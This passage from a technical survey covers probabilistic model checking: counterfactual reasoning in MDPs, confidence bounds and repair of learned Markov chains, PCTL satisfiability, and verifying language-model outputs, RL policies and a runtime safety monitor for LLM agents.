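next state = f(state, action, U)

The random variable U stands for everything else that affects the step, so the next state is certain once U is known. To evaluate a counterfactual, the checker infers which values of U are compatible with the observed run, changes the policy and recomputes the run with those values. If φ extends beyond the observed run, the checker draws new values of U for the remaining steps.

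*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) defines a counterfactual logic without probabilities and decides it by reduction to model checking for hyperproperties.

### Why the MDP does not contain the answer

Suppose that braking and swerving each lead to a crash with probability 0.2, and that a car braked and crashed. Two causal models could explain these probabilities:

- The road is icy in 20% of runs, and on ice both manoeuvres end in a crash. Swerving would then have led to a crash as well.
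- An obstacle moves into the braking path in 20% of runs and into the swerving path in a different 20%. Swerving would then certainly have prevented the crash.

Both causal models produce the same MDP, so no formula evaluated on the MDP alone can distinguish them, whether it is written in PCTL or any other logic. More experiments with the same labels would not help, because each run shows the result of only one action. Recording ice as part of the state would solve the problem in this example, but the same problem would arise for any randomness left in the larger model.

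Kazemi and Paoletti choose one causal model, the Gumbel-max model. It draws a random number G_{s′} from a Gumbel distribution for each possible next state s′, and moves to the state with the highest value of

log P(s′ | s, a) + G_{s′}

This reproduces the MDP's probabilities exactly. The random numbers do not depend on the action, so two actions with the same probabilities always have the same result. In the example, under this model, swerving would also have led to a crash.

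The Gumbel-max model has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different action can change the observed outcome only to one whose probability it raises relative to that of the observed outcome. This assumption is reasonable for ice but wrong for the moving obstacle.

### Experiments with PCFTL

Kazemi and Paoletti first used a four-by-four grid in which an agent had ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, the agent took a different action from the one its policy chose. They observed runs under a deliberately poor policy and computed that an optimal policy would have succeeded more often. The improvement would have been smaller if the optimal policy had taken over one step later.

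These results are averages over many observed runs, and such an average should equal the new policy's ordinary success probability whichever causal model is correct. The results therefore do not test the choice of causal model, which affects only the answers for individual runs.

The second experiment used neural-network policies in four environments from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The observed policy had trained for 10 million steps and its replacement for only 200 steps. The checker confirmed after 75 to 125 samples that the well-trained policy completed each task with probability at least 0.9. It rejected the same bound for the replacement after 25 to 50 samples. A policy with so little training would presumably have failed an ordinary forward-looking test too, so the experiment shows that the method is fast but doesn't show that counterfactuals add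 anything.

### Bounds over many causal models

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the range of answers over many causal models instead of committing to one. In a small example, the observed run moved from state 0 to state 1, though it could also have moved to state 0 or 2. They ask whether it would have reached state 2 had it started from a different state, from which the MDP moves to state 2 with probability 0.6 and to state 0 with probability 0.4.

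| Assumption | Counterfactual probability of state 2 |
|---|---|
| none | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0.65 |
| stability and monotonicity | 0.6 |

Monotonicity requires, among other things, that an outcome that was possible but did not occur be no more probable in the counterfactual than in the MDP. State 2 can therefore have a probability of at most 0.6 and state 0 at most 0.4. Since the two must add up to 1, their probabilities are exactly 0.6 and 0.4, although the observed run provides no evidence for these values.

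The Gumbel-max value lies outside the range that stability and monotonicity allow. So when Lally and colleagues call a policy robust, they mean robust across the causal models that satisfy both assumptions, and these do not always include the Gumbel-max model, which most earlier work used.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also account for the uncertainty from learning the MDP. They replace each estimated transition probability with a confidence interval and compute bounds over all the MDPs and causal models consistent with those intervals. In a grid world, they used runs of a poor policy to bound the total reward that an optimal policy would have earned, for which the true average was 333.

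| MDP | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned from 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| learned from 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| learned from 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| exact | 249 | 387 | 138 |

More data narrows the gap towards 138. The rest comes from not knowing the causal model, and no further runs would remove it.

The same method finds the smallest number of actions that would have had to change. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of them would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% would have reached it. An analysis based on the Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed to guarantee the result across all the causal models considered. Lally and colleagues state their targets as total rewards and leave complex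 temporal formulas to future work, so nobody has yet combined these bounds with the full language of PCFTL.

### What data cannot confirm

Counterfactual methods for MDPs also assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and its result. Suppose the data come from human drivers who brake mainly when they see ice, and the state does not record ice. Braking then appears more dangerous than it is. Detecting this error requires data beyond the recorded runs, such as a trial that chooses between braking and swerving at random.

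No trial can fully test stability or monotonicity, because both relate the result of the chosen action to the result another action would have had in the same circumstances. An investigator who uses PCFTL to assign blame for a crash should therefore report the range of probabilities under different assumptions, even if it runs from 0 to 1.

A simulator is an exception, because its programmer decides how random numbers affect each step. The investigator can save those numbers and repeat the run with the new policy to get the exact counterfactual for the simulated car. For a real car, the answer still depends on whether the simulator's code links the outcomes of different actions the way the road does.

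## Checking and enforcing constraints on a model learned from data

A model checker computes exact probabilities for a fitted Markov chain, but the chain's transition probabilities are estimates. Its result can therefore be correct for the chain but wrong for the car or robot that produced the data.

### How much data a verdict needs

Suppose a delivery robot must succeed with probability at least 0.99 and has succeeded in 995 of 1,000 recorded runs. The estimate p is 0.995, so the fitted model passes. The usual approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

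p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval starts at 0.991, which seems to support the verdict. With 199 successes in 200 runs, the estimate is still 0.995 and the model still passes, but the interval's lower bound is 0.985.

Even 1,000 runs are not quite enough. The formula is unreliable for rates close to 1, and for 200 runs it gives an impossible upper limit of 1.005. The Wilson interval, which works better for such rates, has a lower limit of 0.988 with 1,000 runs and 0.972 with 200. A robot with a true rate just below 0.99 would have at most five failures in 1,000 runs about 7% of the time, and at most one in 200 runs about 40% of the time. If the observed rate stays at 0.995, the Wilson interval's lower limit exceeds 0.99 only after about 1,520 runs.

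In a chain with loops, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can lead to much larger errors in the probability of an eventual outcome. Suppose we estimate that, at each step, a car stays in its current state with probability 0.98, reaches its goal with probability 0.01 and crashes with probability 0.01. The estimated probability that it eventually crashes is then 0.5. If the true values are 0.005 for the goal and 0.015 for a crash, the probability of an eventual crash is 0.75, although no estimate was off by more than 0.005.

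### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An interval Markov chain gives each transition a range of probabilities. A constraint holds if every chain within the ranges satisfies it.

Suppose the lane-change chain comes from 1,000 runs, of which 490 pass through S1 and 490 through S2. The estimated probability of completing the lane change is 0.89 from S1 and 0.78 from S2, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.86 to 0.92 and 0.74 to 0.82. All other cars slow down. If the probabilities in S0 are exact, the probability of slowing down is at most

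0.49 × 0.14 + 0.49 × 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.216

and at least 0.147. The constraint P≤0.2(F reducedSpeed) therefore holds for the point estimate, 0.1817, but not for the interval chain.

This range is cautious because its endpoints are calculated as if both estimates err in the same direction. Counting the cars that slowed down, 182 out of 1,000, gives a narrower interval of 0.158 to 0.206. But with an interval chain, the same ranges can be used for every formula and every start state.

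In an MDP, each action can have a set of possible distributions over the next state. The set should be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of two of its members. Intervals on the probabilities define such a set, and so does the rule that a distribution must make the observed counts at least a tenth as likely as the best estimate does. The checker works backwards from the target, as in an ordinary MDP, but in each state it also looks for the worst distribution in the set. With intervals, it gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first.

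Ghosh and colleagues cite Puggelli and colleagues, who check PCTL on MDPs with convex uncertainty in polynomial time, and Sadigh and colleagues, who use convex Markov chains to model human drivers.

### A guarantee with a stated confidence

Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, report two numbers, a probability of safety and a confidence in it. A Mealy machine is an automaton that reads an input and produces an output at each step. Their program collects L random input sequences that end safely, then queries the system to find out which inputs in each sequence matter. The safety probability is the number of safe sequences it has found, x, divided by the number of all sequences of that length. The confidence is at least 1 − 1/h if

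L ≥ 2h(x + ln h)

They tested the method on a lane-keeping system with three inputs (steer left, steer right and go straight), using 1,000 samples for each length.

| Steps | Possible sequences | Safe sequences found | Confidence | Safety by this method | Safety in 1,000 random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 23 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 81 | 71 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 243 | 207 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
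| 10 | 59,049 | 988 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The method fails at ten steps because it has to find the safe sequences, and there are about 51,000 of them. By the formula, reaching a confidence of 0.95 would take about two million samples. Plambeck and colleagues consider the stated confidence an advantage over purely statistical methods, but the random sample in the last column also provides one, putting the ten-step probability between about 0.85 and 0.89 with 95% confidence. Both calculations treat all input sequences as equally likely, although real drivers do not steer at random.

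### Model repair

If a learned chain violates a constraint, model repair looks for the smallest change to its probabilities that makes it comply. A parametric model checker treats the changes as unknowns and returns the probability as an expression in them. For P>0.8(F reducedSpeed) on the lane-change chain, Ghosh and colleagues obtained the condition

0.8 < 0.0001(−20000qp + 16700p + 9800q + 1817)

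The same expression follows from these changes to the chain in the table. The moves from S0 to S1 and S2 each lose p, and the move from S0 to S3 gains 2p. In S1 and S2, the move into the new lane loses q and the move to S4 gains q. The probability of slowing down is then

(0.49 − p)(0.11 + q) + (0.49 − p)(0.22 + q) + 0.02 + 2p

which equals 0.1817 + 1.67p + 0.98q − 2pq. Ghosh and colleagues minimised p² + q² under this condition, with all transition probabilities between 0 and 1. The solution was p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601.

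| Move | Learned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| S0 to S1 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| S0 to S2 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| S0 to S3 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| S1 to S5 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| S1 to S4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| S2 to S6 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| S2 to S4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The printed values give 0.79992, which is slightly below the bound, presumably because of rounding. Requiring a slightly higher probability, such as 0.81, would avoid this.

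The repair is the smallest possible for these two parameters, yet it reduces the share of runs in which the car starts a lane change from 98% to 26%. The probability of a path can change by more than the largest change to any transition, although Ghosh and colleagues write that it cannot. Their bound is guaranteed only for single steps. For example, two successive moves with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81. Raising each to 0.99 increases the joint probability to 0.98, a change of 0.17, while each transition changes by only 0.09.

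Such a repair is useful if the chain controls the car, because the new probabilities are instructions and the car will slow down more often. If the chain instead describes human drivers, changing its probabilities does not change how they drive and only makes the description less accurate. The repaired chain predicts 742 moves from S0 to S3 in 1,000 runs, when the data contain 20.

For a third requirement, P<0.1(F reducedSpeed), the solver found no repair, probably because p and q could not be negative and any positive value makes slowing down more probable. On the chain in the table, q = −0.09 and p = 0 would give a probability of 0.0935, which meets the requirement. So "infeasible" may mean only that the parameters the engineer chose cannot express the necessary change.

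### Data repair

Ghosh and colleagues then used data repair, which removes or reweights training examples until the model learned from them meets the requirement. The transition probabilities become functions of the example weights, so the same kind of optimisation applies. They found suitable weights for the third requirement, and a check in PRISM showed that the retrained chain met it.

In the lane-change example, if 182 of 1,000 cars slow down, the program has to delete 92 of those runs to bring the share below 0.1. That is reasonable if the deleted runs are faulty recordings, but if they are genuine, the program has deleted about half of the evidence that the constraint fails.

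The 2018 paper by Ghosh and colleagues describes a more extreme case, in which a message had to cross a network of nine wireless sensors from one corner to the opposite one. The constraint limited the expected number of forwarding attempts. The learned model met a limit of 100. For a limit of 40, model repair lowered the probabilities that nodes ignore a message by 0.045 and 0.04. Model repair could not meet a limit of 19, so they used data repair. The resulting weights removed almost every failed attempt from the data, which raised the estimated probability of successful forwarding from 0.4 to over 0.9999 and lowered the probability that two of the nodes ignore a message from 0.5 to 0.05.

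The repaired model meets the limit, but the sensors still fail as often as before. Data repair therefore needs independent evidence that the deleted examples are wrong. The optimisation cannot provide this evidence, because it chooses which examples to delete by how they affect whether the model meets the constraint.

### Repair beyond PCTL

The 2018 paper states the reduction to optimisation for PCTL, on Markov chains and MDPs, and leaves LTL to future work except in reward repair. In general, the conditions in the optimisation problem contain ratios of polynomials, because loops in the chain lead to divisions.

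In *Model Repair Revamped*, Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2019) call the extension from reachability to PCTL* "rather straightforward". It is straightforward because the automaton for an LTL formula does not depend on the transition probabilities. A checker can therefore build the product of the automaton and a chain with some unknown probabilities, then compute a reachability probability as before.

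Comparisons between probabilities fit into the same scheme. In the loan process used to illustrate HyperPCTL, let r be the share of applications that the review approves. Equal approval requires

0.4 + 0.2r = 0.3 + 0.7r

so r must be 0.2. If the data gave r = 0.3, the two applicants would have approval probabilities of 0.46 and 0.51, and a repair could lower r to 0.2. A conditional bound similarly becomes a bound on the ratio of two expressions.

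For signals, C2TL and PrSTL planners need no separate repair step, because the constraint is already part of the planning problem.

All the repairs above change only the probabilities of the chain's existing transitions. Češka and colleagues also allow a repair to add or remove transitions. The engineer lists a few options for each uncertain part of the model, and each combination of options defines one chain. Twenty parts with two options each give more than a million chains.

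One method treats the options as actions in a single MDP. If even the most favourable policy misses the bound, the program rejects all the chains at once. If the result is inconclusive, it splits them into smaller groups. Another method checks one chain at a time. When a chain fails, the program finds a fragment that already violates the bound and discards every chain containing that fragment. Neither method is fast in all cases, because finding a suitable chain is NP-complete.

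### Can one model satisfy all the constraints?

Before enforcing several constraints, an engineer should check whether any model can satisfy them all. In the lane-change chain, almost every car ends up in exactly one of S4, S5 and S6, so P>0.8(F reducedSpeed) and P>0.3(F changedLane) cannot both hold, whatever the transition probabilities. They could both hold in a chain where a car can slow down first and change lanes later.

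If the number of states is fixed, the question is decidable, because a program can translate it into a statement about real numbers and algorithms exist for deciding such statements. This case usually applies to a learned model, because a person has already chosen its states. The calculation is then model repair with all the constraints imposed at once.

No algorithm can decide for every PCTL formula whether some Markov chain satisfies it, if the chain may have any number of states. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* proves this by encoding in PCTL a simple program with two counters, which it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. A state of the chain represents a counter's value by the probabilities of moving next to a state labelled a and to one labelled b. The formula forces these probabilities to change from state to state as the counter does.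 A finite chain can satisfy the formula only if the program goes through finitely many configurations, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The proof uses ordinary formulas, which for finite chains combine "next" and "within two steps" with a single "always, with probability 1". The problem is even harder if infinite chains also count as models, and no set of proof rules can then derive exactly the formulas that hold in every chain. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) proves the result for infinite chains with "eventually" as the only basic temporal operator.

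Either of two restrictions makes the problem decidable. The first is that a formula's truth depends only on a fixed number of steps, as it does when every constraint has a deadline. Every satisfiable formula then has a tree-shaped model of limited size, which a program can search for. Safety constraints for a car usually need deadlines anyway. The second restriction allows only the bounds "probability 0", "above 0", "below 1" and "probability 1". According to *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018), the problem is then EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

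### Language models as trees of possible texts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a checker can read the transition probabilities directly instead of estimating them from runs. Checking is still difficult because there are so many possible texts.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* follows only the most probable tokens at each step, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k. All other continuations go to one terminal state. Each remaining state represents the text so far as a number, such as a sentiment score or a count of gendered words.

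One experiment started with "The player won because" and covered the next five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability of text leaning towards male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms.

The paper interprets this as a male bias, but both numbers are lower bounds, and the pruned text could reverse the result. The method may discard 20% of the probability at each step, which compounds to 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% after five tokens, and more if the limit of 15 tokens applies first.

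Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) account for this loss in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. The true probability that a complete output has a desired property φ lies between the value for the pruned chain and that value plus the total probability of the paths cut off. By default, their program cuts off tokens with probability below 0.5%, paths with probability below 0.01% and texts longer than 20 tokens.

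They tested the method on a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part. Each plan must begin with exactly one shape-giving operation, continue with any refining operations and end with any finishing ones. The table shows versions of the model trained on different shares of the data. The last column gives the share of test parts for which the checker proved that the order has at least a 0.9 probability of being right.

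| Training data used | Test accuracy | Average probability of complete plans in the pruned chain | Parts with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

The 15% model makes no mistakes on the test set, but the checker can verify the order for only 58% of the parts. The pruned chain contained no wrongly ordered plan for any of the four models, so the other proofs are missing because some text was left unexplored, not because the checker found errors. For the 15% model, the average probability of a wrong order could be anything from 0 to 0.093.

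Test accuracy is based only on the plan made of the most probable tokens, whereas these proofs apply to random sampling. They also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For the 30% and 70% models, at least 97% of parts had a proof at temperatures up to 1.0, but the share fell sharply at 1.3.

The checker can also enforce the order without changing the model. A version of the model trained on 1% of the data found the correct plan for 47% of parts when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled ten plans per part at a temperature of 0.5, almost every part had at least one plan in the right order, which a program could select. However, the ten plans included the correct one for only 56% of parts.

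The method is much less informative for a larger molecule-generating model, which has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Each of the 200 prompts took about nine minutes. For 90 of them, the pruned chain contained at least one chemically valid molecule, and the probability of a valid molecule averaged 0.084 across these prompts. But complete outputs accounted for only 0.248 of the probability, so the true value could be as high as 0.84. Most of this gap must come from pruning improbable tokens and paths, because the length limit cut off only 0.018 of the probability on average over all prompts. Spieker and colleagues instead attribute most of the gap to the length limit.

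PCTL can express only some conditions on a whole run, but this matters less in these chains because each state corresponds to the complete text so far. A program can check that text for any property, however complicated, and label the state accordingly. The manufacturing constraint is written as F ordered, and ordinary code decides which plans are "ordered". A single PCTL formula still cannot compare prompts. The 2025 paper replaced "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock" and found different probabilities of male terms. It checked each prompt separately and compared the results afterwards, but HyperPCTL could express the comparison as one constraint.

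### Learned policies and agents

COOL-MC is a tool that checks a trained reinforcement-learning policy against PCTL properties, given an MDP of the environment. Starting from the initial state, it runs the policy's network to get an action, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats the process from those states. The result is the policy's Markov chain, which can be much smaller than the full MDP. The size of the network hardly matters, because the tool runs it only once per state. The verdict is exact for this policy in this MDP, so any mismatch with reality comes from the model of the environment.

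Spieker and colleagues also cite MOSAIC, which combines a neural controller and its environment into an MDP or an interval MDP before checking PCTL. The intervals allow one abstract state to represent many real situations whose probabilities differ slightly.

An agent based on a language model usually has no ready-made MDP, so *ProbGuard* learns a Markov chain from recorded runs. While the agent works, a monitor looks up its current abstract state and the probability that it will stay safe from there. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. In driving scenarios, its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds before one at stricter thresholds.

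For household agents, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks the agent completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but preserved fewer of these tasks. The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds of delay for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

Estimation error also affects models learned from data. In ProbGuard's example of a kitchen robot, the estimated probability of turning on the stove is 31/184, or 0.168, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.22.

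More data would narrow that interval but would not recover the information that the abstraction omits. Suppose that in half of all tasks, the robot leaves the kitchen one step after turning on the stove. In the other half, it stays for nine steps and turns the stove off on the tenth. The abstract state "stove on, in kitchen" is the same in both cases. Two runs, one of each kind, contain 11 transitions from this state, only one of which is the robot leaving the kitchen, so the fitted chain gives leaving a probability of 1/11 at each step.

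The chain correctly predicts that the robot leaves with the stove on in half of all runs. But it puts the probability of leaving on the first step at 0.09 instead of 0.5. If the robot is still there after that step, it will certainly stay until the stove is off, yet the monitor continues to report a risk of 0.5. Data from more runs would not correct either error.

For driving, ProbGuard uses a richer specification language, a part of signal temporal logic that includes rules requiring a response within a certain time. It translates these specifications into an automaton and applies the product construction to the learned chain. The same approach can count how long the robot has been away from a lit stove. But adding an automaton after learning doesn't change the estimated probabilities. Making them depend on the number of steps since the stove came on would require learning the chain again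 with that number as part of its state.
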